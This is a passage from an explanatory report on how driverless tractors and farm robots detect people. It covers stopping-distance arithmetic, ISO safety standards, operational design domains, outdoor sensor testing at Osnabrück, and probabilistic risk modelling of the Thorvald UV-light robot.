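A machine that detects a person too late is little better than one that does not detect the person at all. The distance it needs to stop is

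d = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and a is the rate at which they slow it. The table assumes a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second every second, which is gentler than in the earlier examples. The figures are rounded.

| | 12 km/h | 20 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance before braking begins | 1.7 m | 2.8 m |
| Braking distance | 2.8 m | 7.7 m |
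| Total stopping distance | 4.4 m | 10.5 m |
| Time to stop | 2.2 s | 3.3 s |
| Distance a person walks in that time | 3.5 m | 5.2 m |
| Detection range needed if the person walks towards the machine | 7.9 m | 15.7 m |

Raising the speed by two thirds more than doubles the stopping distance, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The detection range in the last row includes no safety margin, so a maker would add one for wet ground, worn brakes and errors in measuring distance.

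The walking speed in the table, 1.6 metres per second, comes from ISO 13855, a general standard on how far safeguards should be from dangerous machinery. ARRNet also uses ISO 13855 to calculate safe stopping margins for robots. But the standard (ISO, 2010) does not cover people who run, jump or fall, and it has no data specific to children. This matters more on a farm than in most factories, because families live there and neighbours walk through.

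The same figures determine how wide the hazard zone must be. If the tractor travels at 20 km/h with a 12-metre implement, someone walking in from the side covers 5.2 metres before it stops. The zone would have to extend that far on each side of the implement, making it more than 22 metres wide. A child running at 4 metres per second covers 13 metres in that time, so the zone would have to be about 38 metres wide. A zone that large would cause more unnecessary stops, for example when somebody walks along a track beside the field.

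The warning zone has to reach further, since an alarm is useful only if people have time to react. With the same delay and braking, a tractor moving at 19 km/h, the top speed of Deere's kit, must begin its stop when a person walking towards it is 14.6 metres away. If the cameras detect that person at their full range of 24 metres and the horn sounds at once, the person has about 1.4 seconds to react before the stop must begin.

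ISO (2024) warns that detection can also slow down during work if the same processor is running other programs. Another half-second of delay at 20 km/h adds 2.8 metres to the stopping distance.

The formula also gives the maximum safe speed for a given detection range. If dust cuts the range at which the sensors can detect a motionless person to 6 metres, the tractor must drive no faster than 4 metres per second, or 14.4 km/h, to stop in time. At 3 metres, the limit falls to about 9 km/h. The tractor can adjust its speed to the dust only if its software detects that the sensors' range has shortened.

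### Performance levels and failure rates

The calculation also assumes that the brakes, computers and wiring work. ISO 18497 relies on other standards for this. ISO allows a maker to assess functional safety under either ISO 25119, written for tractors and farm machinery, or ISO 13849, which covers machinery in general.

Under ISO 25119, the designer of a function, such as braking for an obstacle, assesses how severe an injury its failure could cause, how often people are near the danger, and how easily the driver or a bystander could avoid harm. These three factors set the required performance level, from a (least demanding) to e (most demanding). Removing the driver can raise the level, because nobody on board can brake when the automatic system fails.

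Higher levels call for more reliable hardware and more rigorous software development. A designer might duplicate a circuit so that one half can stop the tractor if the other fails, or add self-checks that catch more faults before they do harm. ISO 13849 also gives each level a range for the average rate of dangerous failures:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
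|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 3 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | 1 in 1 million to 3 in 1 million | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 10 million to 100 million hours |

ISO 25119 uses the same letters but defines its levels mainly by hardware and software design, so these rates are only a rough guide to them.

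A fleet of 1,000 tractors, each working 500 hours a year, would have about one dangerous failure every two years if their braking function just met level d, and about 50 a year if it just met level a. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because usually no one would be in the way at that moment.

Manufacturers cannot demonstrate such low failure rates by observing a few tractors, so designers calculate them from component lifetimes, the circuit layout and the share of faults that the self-checks catch. This works for relays and valves because their makers have long records of how these parts fail, but there are no comparable records of how often a neural network fails to recognise a person in a dusty field.

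### When nothing has failed and the machine still misses a person

Functional safety leaves out detection capability, which is how well a working sensor system finds a person in the real conditions of use.

Suppose a person stands in a tractor's path once every 1,000 hours, and the sensors miss one person in 1,000. That makes one dangerous miss per million hours, which equals the highest failure rate allowed at level d. If these encounters happen in dust and the sensors miss one person in 20, the rate rises to 50 per million hours, which would be in the range for level a, even though no component has failed. Upgrading the brake controller from level d to level e would barely reduce the total rate of dangerous events.

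Part 2 of ISO 18497 requires makers to prevent missed detections, late detections, misclassification and errors in location, and it lists 28 typical causes. Some are faults, such as an erratic power supply, but many can affect equipment that is working properly. A thermal camera may miss a person whose temperature matches the surroundings, as can happen on a hot afternoon. The software may also have been trained on examples that do not represent the field well enough.

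However, the same part also states that no sensor works perfectly in all conditions, so a maker can't satisfy the requirement literally. Somebody has to decide how many missed detections are acceptable. Part 2 has an annex on obstacle detection performance, but it is informative, which means makers don't have to follow it. Measurements, including those from an outdoor test stand in Osnabrück, Germany, are beginning to supply some of the missing evidence.

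The car industry has a separate standard for this problem, ISO 21448, published in 2022. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning dangers that arise when a system works as built but its design is not good enough for the situation, such as when a car brakes too late because low sun has blinded a working camera. It complements ISO 26262, the industry's functional safety standard, which would apply if the car braked too late because the camera's cable had broken.

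ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. For a known hazard, such as low sun, developers can improve the system or restrict where and when it operates, and then test the result. They must also use varied driving and simulation to search for unknown hazards. Before release, they must set a criterion for acceptable risk and show that the remaining risk meets it.

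A tractor maker could follow the same steps, although ISO wrote the standard for road vehicles. The maker would have to set and state its own limit on missed detections, which regulators and buyers could then question. The search for unknown hazards would be the hardest part to copy. A company with a few thousand driverless hours has had little chance to find rare hazards, and hours on flat Midwestern fields may reveal little about the hazards on a hillside in Austria.

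### Describing where the machine may work

If a machine can't detect people reliably in fog, its maker can declare that it must not work in fog. Together, such limits define the machine's operational design domain. The term comes from driverless cars, and Felske and colleagues adapted it to farming in November 2025.

Their version has four categories: the work process, the scenery (such as soil and slope), the environment (such as weather, light and dust) and moving objects. The work process has its own category because the work changes the field.

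The domain excludes anything it does not mention. Once it mentions something, it includes every variety unless a more detailed entry narrows it. For instance, an entry for "tractors" covers all tractors, but adding "green tractors" excludes the red ones. This keeps the description short, but a broad entry can include conditions nobody considered.

Developers look for such mistakes by imagining scenes and comparing each one with the description. One of the paper's two worked examples is a tractor that cultivates stubble by itself. Its initial domain covers fields anywhere in Europe with stubble up to 15 centimetres high, at any hour and on any soil, as long as it is not raining, snowing or hailing. The tractor must detect people but does not have to detect anything else.

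Six imagined scenes then expose problems. Slopes in the foothills of the Alps may be too steep for safe operation, so the domain is limited to slopes of no more than 10%, or about 6 degrees. A winter scene leads to the exclusion of snow and frozen ground, and a scene in dense fog leads to a minimum visibility of 50 metres. Collecting data for every condition in Europe would be too complex, so the domain is also limited to Germany, with one model of tractor and one implement.

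One change excludes people 2 metres tall or more from the domain, because the imagined software might mistake one at the edge of the field for a tree. Felske and colleagues present the example as simplified and hypothetical, but it shows a limit of the method. Excluding tall people from the description does not keep them out of the field, and a tractor that mistakes a tall neighbour for a tree cannot detect that it has left its domain.

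The paper's other example, a driverless wheat harvest, handles this better. The domain at first allows people in the field only inside machines, but the scenes then include a walker with a dog and spectators with umbrellas. Felske and colleagues conclude that nobody can effectively keep people out under normal conditions, so they add people to the domain, with and without objects in their hands, and the harvester has to detect them.

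A visibility limit for dust helps only if the machine can measure visibility while it works. On every other pass, when the wind is behind the tractor, its own dust could also take it out of its domain by cutting visibility below the limit. The maker would then have to choose between frequent stops and a lower limit, which would require sensors that work in thicker dust.

Under this method, a domain counts as verified when nobody can identify another scene that would change it. Verification therefore depends on which scenes the developers think of, and Deere's developers did not think of moths. Felske and colleagues also recommend testing outside the domain, which should show whether a machine gradually becomes less reliable there or suddenly stops detecting people.

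The method builds on ASAM OpenODD, a car industry standard that requires the manufacturer to define the domain but makes the operator responsible for staying within it. On a farm, the operator is usually the farmer, who can read a slope off a map but can hardly judge whether visibility at the far end of a field is 40 or 60 metres.

### Who says that a machine conforms

ISO publishes standards but does not certify machines. In Europe, the manufacturer normally declares that a machine meets the legal safety requirements, although new rules will require an outside body to check some safety systems that use machine learning. *Six Steps to a Safe Machine* (2014), a guide from the German sensor maker SICK, also makes the manufacturer responsible for identifying and evaluating all possible hazards. The manufacturer knows the most about a machine's weaknesses, but it also has a commercial interest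 in finding them acceptable.

Following ISO 18497 is voluntary. ISO explains in the European edition of Part 2 that a manufacturer who follows a standard can gain a "presumption of conformity" with the corresponding legal requirements, but only once the EU has cited that standard in its Official Journal. Even then, according to a table in the same edition, the presumption for Part 2 would apply to only ten entries in the law's long list of requirements, including reliable control systems, warnings and instructions. The table marks starting, stopping, moving parts and overturning as "not covered", so the manufacturer has to deal with those in other ways.

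A buyer may therefore learn little from a maker's statement that a tractor conforms to ISO 18497. It would be more useful to know which parts the maker applied, which hazards it judged significant, in what conditions it tested detection, and who checked the results. An independent certificate would show who checked the results, but not necessarily the rest. It is unclear whether any driverless tractor now on sale has a certificate for the 2024 edition. Felske and colleagues note that there is no worldwide certification for machines, so a maker may need separate approval in different markets.

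A voluntary standard can still have legal consequences. In *Autonomous Agricultural Tractors*, Shutske told California's advisory committee that design standards are often among the first things parties to a lawsuit turn to. After an accident, a maker that had ignored ISO 18497 would have to explain why, but even a maker that had followed it could be asked how often its sensors missed people in dust, and would need test results to answer.

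## Testing whether sensors see a person: the outdoor test stand at Osnabrück

Engineers at Osnabrück University of Applied Sciences in Germany have built an outdoor test stand to measure how well sensors detect a person in real weather. The work began with a driverless feed mixer that moves around a farm at up to 2 metres per second. Its maker, Strautmann, could not find a sensor on the market that could protect people outdoors. Strautmann and the German research ministry funded the project, and the inspection organisation TÜV took part.

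### Fifteen sensors and a child-sized dummy

Eight manufacturers supplied 15 detection systems, each made up of a sensor and the software that decides whether an object is present. *Concept and Realization of a Novel Test Method* (Meltebrink, Ströer and colleagues, 2021) lists six ultrasonic sensors, four lidars, three radars, a stereo camera and a time-of-flight camera, which times reflected light across a whole image at once. Each manufacturer adjusted its own systems for the site, so it could not blame a poor result on the testers' settings. The engineers tested the systems in three groups, one group at a time, because sensors that work on the same principle can interfere with each other.

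The stand is on a farm, between a silage store and a cultivated field. It has two motorised frames on a concrete base 10 metres long and 6 metres wide. One frame moves the sensors at 2 metres per second, and the other moves a dummy at 2.3 metres per second, about the pace of a jogger.

A test run starts every three hours, day and night, all year. Extra runs start when the weather station detects conditions such as rain or fog. Meltebrink, Komesker and colleagues (2022), in *REDA*, count at least eight runs on each of 250 days, with three patterns of movement in each run, or more than 6,000 measurements per system. A fog chamber or rain simulator usually produces one kind of weather at a time, whereas the stand also gets combinations, such as drizzle and wind after dark. However, the engineers cannot choose the weather, and a year may pass without some extremes.

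The dummy represents a child of six or seven. Car testers use the same model to check automatic emergency brakes, but its normal clothing reflects 40% to 60% of near-infrared light, the kind many lidars emit, which makes it easy to detect. The engineers therefore dressed it in black cotton that reflects less than 2%. A standard for driverless industrial trucks requires only 2% to 6%, so a lidar that detects this darker dummy should also detect most people of its size. The dummy's radar echo is weaker than a grown man's, as a child's would be.

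### Mapping where the sensor responds

The manufacturer defines an area of ground where its system must signal any object. The dummy zigzags through this area and past its edges, first from side to side and then lengthwise. Every six milliseconds, a computer records where the sensor and the dummy are and whether the system is signalling a detection. If only the dummy is moving, it travels about 14 millimetres between records.

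These records form dense lines of dots when plotted on a plan. Software draws an outline around the dots where the system signalled a detection, and the engineers call the outlined area the "real environment detection area", or REDA. They then lay it over the area the manufacturer set. They count a missed detection if the system gave no signal while the dummy was inside the set area, and a false detection if it gave a signal while the dummy was outside.

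The shape of the measured area matters as well as its size. In two of the measurements, a radar and a stereo camera each covered 20 square metres. The engineers compared them using a measure of compactness:

compactness = 4π × area / perimeter²

A circle has a compactness of 1 and a square about 0.79. The camera's area was a single piece with a compactness of 0.82. The radar's area was split into several pieces, with a compactness of 0.16, so a person could have stood in a gap between the pieces without triggering a signal. These two measurements illustrate the method and do not show that cameras are generally better than radar.

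The method works for any kind of sensor because it needs only a yes or no from each system. But a yes does not show what the system detected. If fog triggers a lidar while the dummy happens to be in the set area, the computer records a correct detection. The 2021 design addressed this for systems that also give an object's position by comparing that position with the dummy's. The 2022 paper describes this check as a possible future extension.

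### What fog did to a lidar

Meltebrink and colleagues illustrate the method with a two-dimensional lidar, which scans a single plane. The lidar stood still while the dummy moved, and its fog and rain filters were off. The engineers sort visibility into eight classes, from class 1 (10 to 16 kilometres) to class 8 (less than 50 metres).

| Visibility | Area in which the lidar signalled a detection |
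|---|---|
| Not reduced by fog | Close to the set area |
| 888 metres (class 5), at night, no rain or wind | Much smaller than the set area, with a gap inside it |
| Less than 200 metres (class 7 or 8) | Much larger than the set area |

The first and last rows are the more useful comparison because their measurements used identical settings. Meltebrink and colleagues conclude that in the thicker fog the lidar was detecting both the fog and the dummy.

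By a rough calculation, fog with a visibility of 200 metres removes only about 16% of a laser pulse's light on the way to a dummy 5.75 metres away and back. This assumes that fog affects the laser as it does visible light. The dummy should therefore remain easy to detect, but droplets near the sensor cause problems by sending back echoes of their own. At 24 metres, the fog would remove about half the light, so a system that must detect people at that distance would also be more likely to miss them.

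The paper gives percentages only for the measurement at 888 metres. Of the lidar's detections, 78.2% came while the dummy was inside the set area and 21.8% while it was outside. Of the non-detections, 25.7% came while the dummy was inside and 74.3% while it was outside. The paper's formulas instead define these figures as shares of all the points inside or outside the area. That definition cannot fit the figures, because the detections and non-detections inside the area would then add up to 103.9% rather than 100%.

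The 25.7% figure is easy to mistake for the miss rate, which depends on how often the lidar signalled overall. The lidar missed the dummy at about 25% of the points inside the area if it signalled at half of all the points, and at about 40% if it signalled at a third of them.

Either rate would be alarming for a safety sensor, but this measurement was unusually poor. In 141 measurements with the same settings, the set area was within one standard deviation of the average measured area. The area measured at 888 metres was well below that range. The light fog or something else about that night could have been the cause.

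The engineers also overlaid the lidar's results for rain, fog, wind, brightness and humidity, and kept only the area it covered in all five. Fog reduced this area the most. The engineers show the effect in diagrams, without scores for each weather class, so it is unclear from the paper how quickly the lidar's performance declines as fog thickens or rain gets heavier.

The lidar's reaction time also made a difference. In the same weather, the measured area matched the set area better at 80 milliseconds than at 320. The dummy moves 18 centimetres in 80 milliseconds and 74 centimetres in 320, so a slow system signals late when the dummy enters the area and keeps signalling after it has left.

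### Three scores for a sensor

A machine designer choosing between sensors cannot study thousands of maps. Komesker, Meltebrink and colleagues (2024), in *Validation Scores to Evaluate the Detection Capability of Sensor Systems*, therefore reduce each map to three percentages:

reliability = points inside the area with a detection / all points inside

availability = points outside the area without a detection / all points outside

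usability = all correct points / all points

A low reliability score means that the system misses people. A low availability score means that it will cause false stops.

In the paper's example, which does not use real data, reliability is 84.44%, availability is 90.96% and usability is 88.67%. A set of 256 points, with 90 inside the area and 166 outside, could produce exactly these scores. If the system signals a detection at 76 of the points inside, its reliability is 76/90. If it correctly signals nothing at 151 of the points outside, its availability is 151/166. Its usability is the share of all points where it is right, which is 227/256.

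Before calculating the scores, the researchers correct for reaction time. They shift the edge of the set area by the distance the dummy travels before the system can respond, and discard points close to the new edge. This separates slow systems from those that fail to detect the dummy, but it also allows a slow system to have a perfect reliability score. A designer who relied on the score alone would fail to account for the distance the machine travels during the delay.

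The scores also measure the share of points at which the system detects a person. A system could therefore score 90% by detecting everyone only after they have crossed a tenth of the area, or by detecting nine out of ten people immediately and never detecting the tenth. A single measurement can contain up to 25,000 points, but they are only milliseconds apart, so they are far weaker evidence than 25,000 separate encounters would be.

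This makes it hard to set a pass mark. Komesker and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, that a reliability score above 90% might qualify a sensor for performance level c. If such a sensor missed one person in ten, and someone stood in the machine's path once every 1,000 hours, as in the previous section's example, there would be 100 dangerous misses per million hours. Level c allows at most three dangerous failures in that time.

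Five of the paper's six authors worked for SICK, which sells laser scanners and other sensors and supplied the data for the analysis. This conflict of interest matters little for the formulas, which are standard and which anybody can check, but it matters more for the pass mark, because a sensor maker benefits if its products qualify easily.

### Why a scanner that stops for dust is safe and useless

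Komesker and colleagues describe a simple way to protect people around a tractor, using laser scanners that meet the required performance level and stop the tractor whenever they detect anything in the hazard zone. But the tractor would also stop for dust and plants, so it might hardly move in a dry field.

The table uses the 256 points from the earlier example to compare the scores of the original system, one that dust triggers all the time, and a broken one that never gives a signal.

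| | Original system | Always signals | Never signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 84.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Availability | 91.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Usability | 88.7% | 35.2% | 64.8% |

The scanner in the dust never misses the dummy, so its reliability is perfect, but a tractor that relies on it cannot do any work. The broken system scores higher on usability only because most of the points are outside the set area. Usability therefore depends partly on how much of the surrounding ground the engineers include in the test, and is a poor basis for choosing a safety sensor.

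Constant false stops can also become dangerous. Komesker and colleagues warn that an owner may bypass the sensor to get the work done, which leaves the machine with no protection. They advise choosing a sensor for an autonomous machine by its reliability. In their hypothetical example, a sensor with 99% reliability and 89% availability suits such a machine better than one with 87% reliability and 95% availability. The second sensor might suit a machine whose operator is still involved.

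Designers can reduce the false stops by changing how a lidar handles its echoes. A single laser pulse may return one echo from a dust cloud and another from the surface behind it. *Autoware in Construction* (2026), which covers open-source driving software on construction sites, reports that a lidar set to keep only the strongest echo mostly recorded the cloud when the dust was dense and close. Keeping the last echo preserved more of the ground and objects behind the dust.

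In the same work, a vehicle raised a dense cloud of dust in front of some cones and a mannequin. The dust returned weak echoes and the mannequin strong ones, so software could filter out the dust by discarding weak echoes from above the ground. But a person in dark clothes also returns a weak echo. A filter that works with a pale mannequin might also remove the Osnabrück dummy in its black cotton, and the tractor would not stop for it.

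Dust affects cameras mainly by hiding the person. *RB-Dust* (2023) studied this with a camera on a stationary boom and a tractor driving underneath it. The setup produced pairs of images of the same scene with and without dust, in nearly constant light, which developers can use to test dust-removal software. In September 2026 the paper's lead author proposed a dust test site, but it is still a concept.

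### Faster machines and fields with crops

The Osnabrück stand is better suited to the feed mixer than to a tractor. With the delay and braking assumed in the previous section's table, a machine travelling at 2 metres per second stops within 2 metres. In the 1.5 seconds this takes, the dummy can run about 3.5 metres towards it, so the sensor must detect the dummy at about 5.5 metres. The stand can test areas up to 5.75 metres long, which is just enough.

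It would not be enough for every child. Five-year-olds can run at about 3.5 metres per second, according to figures that Meltebrink and colleagues cite, so the sensor would have to detect one more than 7 metres away. A tractor at 20 km/h needs nearly 16 metres even if the person is only walking.

The stand also has a flat concrete base with nothing growing between the sensor and the dummy, and the dummy is always upright. A slope, a row of maize or engine vibration could each change the results. Meltebrink and colleagues therefore regard the stand as a way to select sensors, which engineers must then test on the machine. All the results come from one farm, so they also apply better to wet German winters than to dusty conditions in California's Central Valley.

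A larger German test field addresses some of these limits. *AI-TEST-FIELD* (Krause, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) describes an L-shaped rail, 100 metres long, that carries cameras and lidars past row crops, grassland and fallow land. The researchers test detection at up to 30 metres with two pedestrian dummies at surveyed positions. Because the sensors repeat the same path, the researchers can compare a view of a dummy in short spring plants with the same view in summer. *A Tool Set for Development and Testing of Perception Systems in Agriculture* (Krause, Röttgermann and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team has recorded a broad set of comparable data in different weather and vegetation for studying how both affect sensors.

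Manufacturers can also pay for tests in artificial weather. agrifoodTEF, a European network of test facilities for farm technology, offers to test farm robots' detection systems in rain and fog at Clermont-Ferrand in France. A manufacturer's representative configures the system, and the customer receives a report on missed detections and false alarms. Buyers and regulators see the results only if the customer shares them.

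ARRNet's *HRI* (2025) describes a simpler British procedure. A robot stands still while a person or a dummy appears in front of it, and an observer records whether the robot signals a detection. Testers vary the distance, the angle, the lighting and how much of the person is hidden. This gives a detection rate for each situation, which is easier to relate to real encounters than a share of logged points. But the conditions are mild, with firm, dry ground and light of 100 to 1,000 lux. Full daylight is at least ten times brighter, so the test would not show whether low sun blinds a camera.

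### People who are lying down, crouching or hidden

Farm workers bend, kneel and climb ladders, and someone who has collapsed in front of a machine cannot get out of its way. Engineers recognised this problem long before driverless tractors went on sale. *Human Detection and Tracking in Agriculture*, from NREC, a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes driverless tractors that had covered more than 2,400 kilometres in a citrus orchard. A key limit on their use was the difficulty of detecting people who were lying down or partly hidden by branches and weeds.

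The centre's researchers then published 76,662 labelled images of such people in *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2017). They recorded the images in an orange grove and an apple orchard, using stereo cameras on a tractor and a pickup truck. The people stood, crouched, walked across the vehicle's path and climbed ladders. For safety, the researchers used a mannequin to show someone falling or lying in the row.

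They tested three leading detection programs that had done well on images of city streets, but this success did not carry over directly to the orchards. Their own program, which used more of the scene around each possible person, did substantially better. These programs are now old, and their error rates would be a poor guide to how well a tractor sold in 2026 detects people. The reasons orchards are difficult have changed less. Leaves move in the wind, weeds hide legs, and a person lying down has a different outline from a pedestrian.

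The main test is also easier than a real orchard because it leaves out people who are less than 30% visible. They were excluded because even human labellers often could not identify them without looking at the images before and after. Lying figures were more hidden in the orange grove, where the weeds were taller. About one in 17 images of people in the grove showed an unusual pose, such as lying, falling or standing on a ladder, compared with one in six in the apple orchard. A program could therefore do well overall while missing most of the people on the ground in the orange grove.

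As with Deere's software, false alarms limit how sensitive such a program can be. Pezzementi and colleagues compared the programs at false-alarm rates from one in ten images to one in 1,000. Their cameras took 7.5 images a second, so even the lowest rate would produce 27 false alarms an hour. The researchers assumed that further filtering would remove many of these, but a filter could also discard correct detections of a person who is visible through the leaves in only a few images.

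Another approach, like that of Deere's 2022 tractor, is to treat anything unfamiliar as an obstacle. In its survey of orchard safety systems, *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* mentions a proposal that robots avoid whatever they cannot classify as crop or normal surroundings, and use radar to detect objects through vegetation. Radar could help detect a worker crouching behind leaves, though the person's echo would still have to stand out from those of wet plants, trunks and posts.

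*Unsupervised Memory-Enhanced Video Transformers* (2026) applies the first of these ideas to a small weeding robot in France. The developers trained its software on 5,400 images of rapeseed fields without obstacles so that it would flag anything that did not fit, including, in principle, a person lying in the crop. They tested it on 3,000 images from rapeseed and 7,800 from maize, which contained tarpaulins, hoses, fence posts and, occasionally, people. With so few people in the images, a good overall score could hide a poor one for people. The robot also moved at no more than 1.2 metres per second, so its software had much more time to respond than it would on a tractor.

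A current miss rate for people crouching or lying in a crop is hard to find. The *Agri-Human Dataset Benchmark* from LCAS, a robotics group at the University of Lincoln in England, provides tools that could help produce one. Researchers can use them to train detection software on images from one setting and test it on another, and to compare ordinary cameras with fisheye ones. The current version covers detection and tracking in camera images, and the group plans to add lidar. To measure how often software misses someone who has fallen, researchers would need enough images of people on the ground to score them separately from people standing.

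## A robot that treats crops with ultraviolet light, and how its risk was calculated

Engineers who haven't measured the miss rate of a machine's sensors can still calculate how dangerous the machine would be at an assumed rate. Researchers in Norway and England did this for Thorvald, a lightweight electric robot that treats strawberries and vines with ultraviolet light at night to control mildew. Its main hazard is the lamp, which can injure the eyes and skin of anyone who comes too close.

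### Light in place of fungicide

Powdery mildew is a fungus that coats leaves and fruit, and growers usually spray sulphur or other fungicides against it. Thorvald's lamps emit UV-C, the short-wavelength ultraviolet light that hospitals use for disinfection. This light stops the fungus from reproducing by damaging its DNA. Daylight helps the fungus repair that damage, so the treatment works best after dark. Strawberries need it about once a week, so a driver would have to work many repetitive night shifts.

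Thorvald began as a research project at the Norwegian University of Life Sciences (NMBU), and its developers founded Saga Robotics in 2016 to sell it. NMBU describes the second version as a set of modules that builders can assemble in different shapes. In a strawberry tunnel, the robot straddles the raised tables that hold the plants, with its lamps pointing inwards. The robots now working in Californian vineyards weigh about 900 pounds (410 kilograms) each, roughly a tenth as much as a tractor and spray rig, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

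A lighter machine does less harm if it hits someone, but its lamp is just as dangerous. Enough UV-C burns the skin and the surface of the eye. The pain usually starts hours later, so a person standing in the light may not realize they need to step away.

### Warnings, sensors, bumpers and stop buttons

Thorvald has no physical barrier to keep people away and relies instead on layers of protection that take effect as a person gets closer. Lights and sounds warn people to keep their distance. If someone approaches anyway, a 3D camera, a lidar or both should detect them, and the robot should stop and switch off the lamp. The last layer consists of emergency stop buttons and bumpers that detect an impact.

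Layers like these are useful when each one can catch what the previous one missed. The bumpers do this for collisions, but neither they nor the buttons help much against the lamp, because anyone close enough to touch them has already been exposed to its light. A passer-by therefore depends almost entirely on the warnings and the sensors for protection from the light.

Guevara, Khalid and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic model-checking of collaborative robots*, note that visitors may not understand the warning lights and that farm workers may not speak the language of a recorded message. They also note that when the robot moves sideways from the end of one row to the next, its sensors don't cover its path because of where they are mounted. An earlier study of the robot's hazards had found that the riskiest situation was a person approaching from the side during this move.

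### A robot, a sensor and a person as state machines

The researchers built their model around that change of row. They presented it at a 2023 conference in the paper *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment*, and posted the paper online again in 2025. One of the six authors worked for Saga Robotics.

The model divides the ground around the robot into a green zone more than 7 metres away, a yellow zone between 3 and 7 metres away, and a red zone within 3 metres. The red zone is the model's hazard zone, and anyone who enters it while the robot is changing rows counts as injured.

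Three linked state machines represent the person, the robot and the sensor system. Each consists of a list of situations and rules for moving between them, and a shared clock advances all three in steps. The person starts out of range and may enter the green, yellow and red zones in turn. The robot treats a row, changes rows or pauses, and spends ten times as long treating rows as changing between them. The sensor system has detected either nobody or someone in the green or yellow zone, and the robot pauses when someone is detected.

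The question for the model is then, in simplified notation:

P = ? [ F (person in red zone ∧ robot changing rows ∧ ticks = t) ]

F means "at some point", ∧ means "and", and t is the number of clock steps. The formula gives the probability that, at step t, the person is in the red zone while the robot is changing rows.

The researchers calculated the risk with PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. PRISM works through every sequence of events the model allows and adds up the probabilities, so it includes rare injuries that an ordinary simulation of thousands of random encounters might miss. The result is exact for the model, but only as realistic as the numbers the researchers put in.

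Some of those numbers describe how people behave. The researchers assumed three levels of awareness, and gave each level its own chance that a person moves one zone closer. The last column below is the product of the other three, which is the chance that a person walks straight into the red zone if nothing stops them.

| Person | Enters green zone | Goes on to yellow | Goes on to red | Walks straight in |
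|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determined to reach the robot | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unaware of the risk but cautious | 70% | 70% | 50% | 24.5% |
| Aware of the risk | 50% | 50% | 30% | 7.5% |

### What better sensors and better-informed people achieve

The researchers compared three levels of sensor performance:

| Sensor system | Detects a person in green zone | Detects a person in yellow zone | Chance of injury |
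|---|---|---|---|
| Absent or broken | 0% | 0% | Above 10% |
| Normal | 40% | 70% | Above 1% |
| High-performance | 99% | 99% | About 100 times lower than with no sensors |

At every level of sensor performance, people who were more aware of the danger were less likely to be injured, but *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* concludes that awareness alone does not reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The normal sensors cut the risk by a factor of 10 and the high-performance sensors by a factor of 100.

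The researchers translate these factors into the four safety integrity levels of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety electronics. With each level up, the protection fails a tenth as often when somebody needs it. The normal sensors reach level 1 and the high-performance ones level 2.

The chance of injury applies to each encounter with a robot, not to an ordinary night's work. Suppose somebody approaches each robot at the end of a row once in every 1,000 nights it works. If 150 robots each work 100 nights a year, there would be 15 encounters a year. A 10% chance of injury would then mean three injuries every two years, and a 1% chance would mean one about every seven years. Locking a gate so that half as many people wander in would halve the number of injuries in either case, whatever sensors the robots used.

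The comparison between sensors and awareness also depends on the assumptions. In the first table, teaching a cautious visitor about the lamp makes that person only about three times less likely to walk straight in. The researchers compared this with a hundredfold improvement in sensors, so training could hardly have had as large an effect. The model is most useful for its intended purpose of comparing designs before anyone builds the robot.

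### Why two chances to detect someone may not be much better than one

A simplified calculation shows how the sensor figures work. Suppose the sensor has one chance to detect a person in the green zone and another in the yellow zone, and that a miss in one has no effect on the other. The chance of missing the person both times is:

Normal sensor: (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.7) = 0.18

High-performance sensor: (1 − 0.99) × (1 − 0.99) = 0.0001

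The normal sensor misses 18% of people, while the better one misses one in 10,000. In the full model, however, the better sensor makes the risk only 100 times lower than with no sensor, the same reduction as a single detection attempt that succeeds 99% of the time. One possible reason is that the person, the robot and the sensor all move on the same clock in the model, so a determined person may already be in the next zone by the time the sensor responds.

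The figure of one in 10,000 also depends on the two misses being independent, which is unlikely when they happen seconds apart in the same weather. Suppose the sensor detects everyone on 98 nights out of 100 but misses half the people in each zone on the other two because of fog. It still detects 99% of people on average. On a foggy night it misses a quarter of people both times, so over all 100 nights it misses one person in 200 both times, which is 50 times the original figure. If the sensor detected no one on one night in 100 and everyone on the rest, it would miss one person in 100 both times, and the second chance to detect them would not reduce the risk.

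The detection rates of 40%, 70% and 99% are also assumptions. Nobody measured them on a Thorvald in a strawberry tunnel, and the Osnabrück results suggest that a sensor's performance can change a great deal from one night to another.

### From the model to a working robot

Adam, Anisi and Ribeiro (2025), in *A Verification Methodology for Safety Assurance of RAS*, extended the work by building a safety controller and fitting it to a Thorvald. The controller uses a camera and image-recognition software, which classified 94% of images correctly in the laboratory. The earlier model required 70%.

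This result is encouraging, but it does not measure how reliably the robot would detect people on a working farm. Classification accuracy includes correct answers on easy images. The test images also came from the same collection as the training images, so they may have had similar lighting and backgrounds. A person in dark clothing at the far end of a tunnel at night could be much harder to recognise.

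The controller's response depends on where the person is and whether they have had training:

| Zone | Trained person | Untrained person |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Sound an alarm | Sound an alarm and slow down |
| Yellow | Sound an alarm and slow down | Switch off the lamp and stop |
| Red | Switch off the lamp and stop | Switch off the lamp and stop |

The milder responses to trained workers save time, because a robot that stopped for every distant worker might not finish the field before dawn. But the lamp stays on if the software mistakes a visitor 4 metres away for a trained worker.

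Adam and colleagues then used another model checker, FDR, to test whether the controller's design always completes the right response within two time units of a detection. The check took a few seconds and found no exceptions. This is stronger evidence than trials would give, because the check covers every sequence of detections the model allows.

However, the proof begins when the controller receives a detection, so it does not cover a person the camera misses. Its time units are also abstract. If one unit were a second, someone walking at 1.6 metres per second could cover 3.2 metres before the lamp went off, most of the way across the yellow zone.

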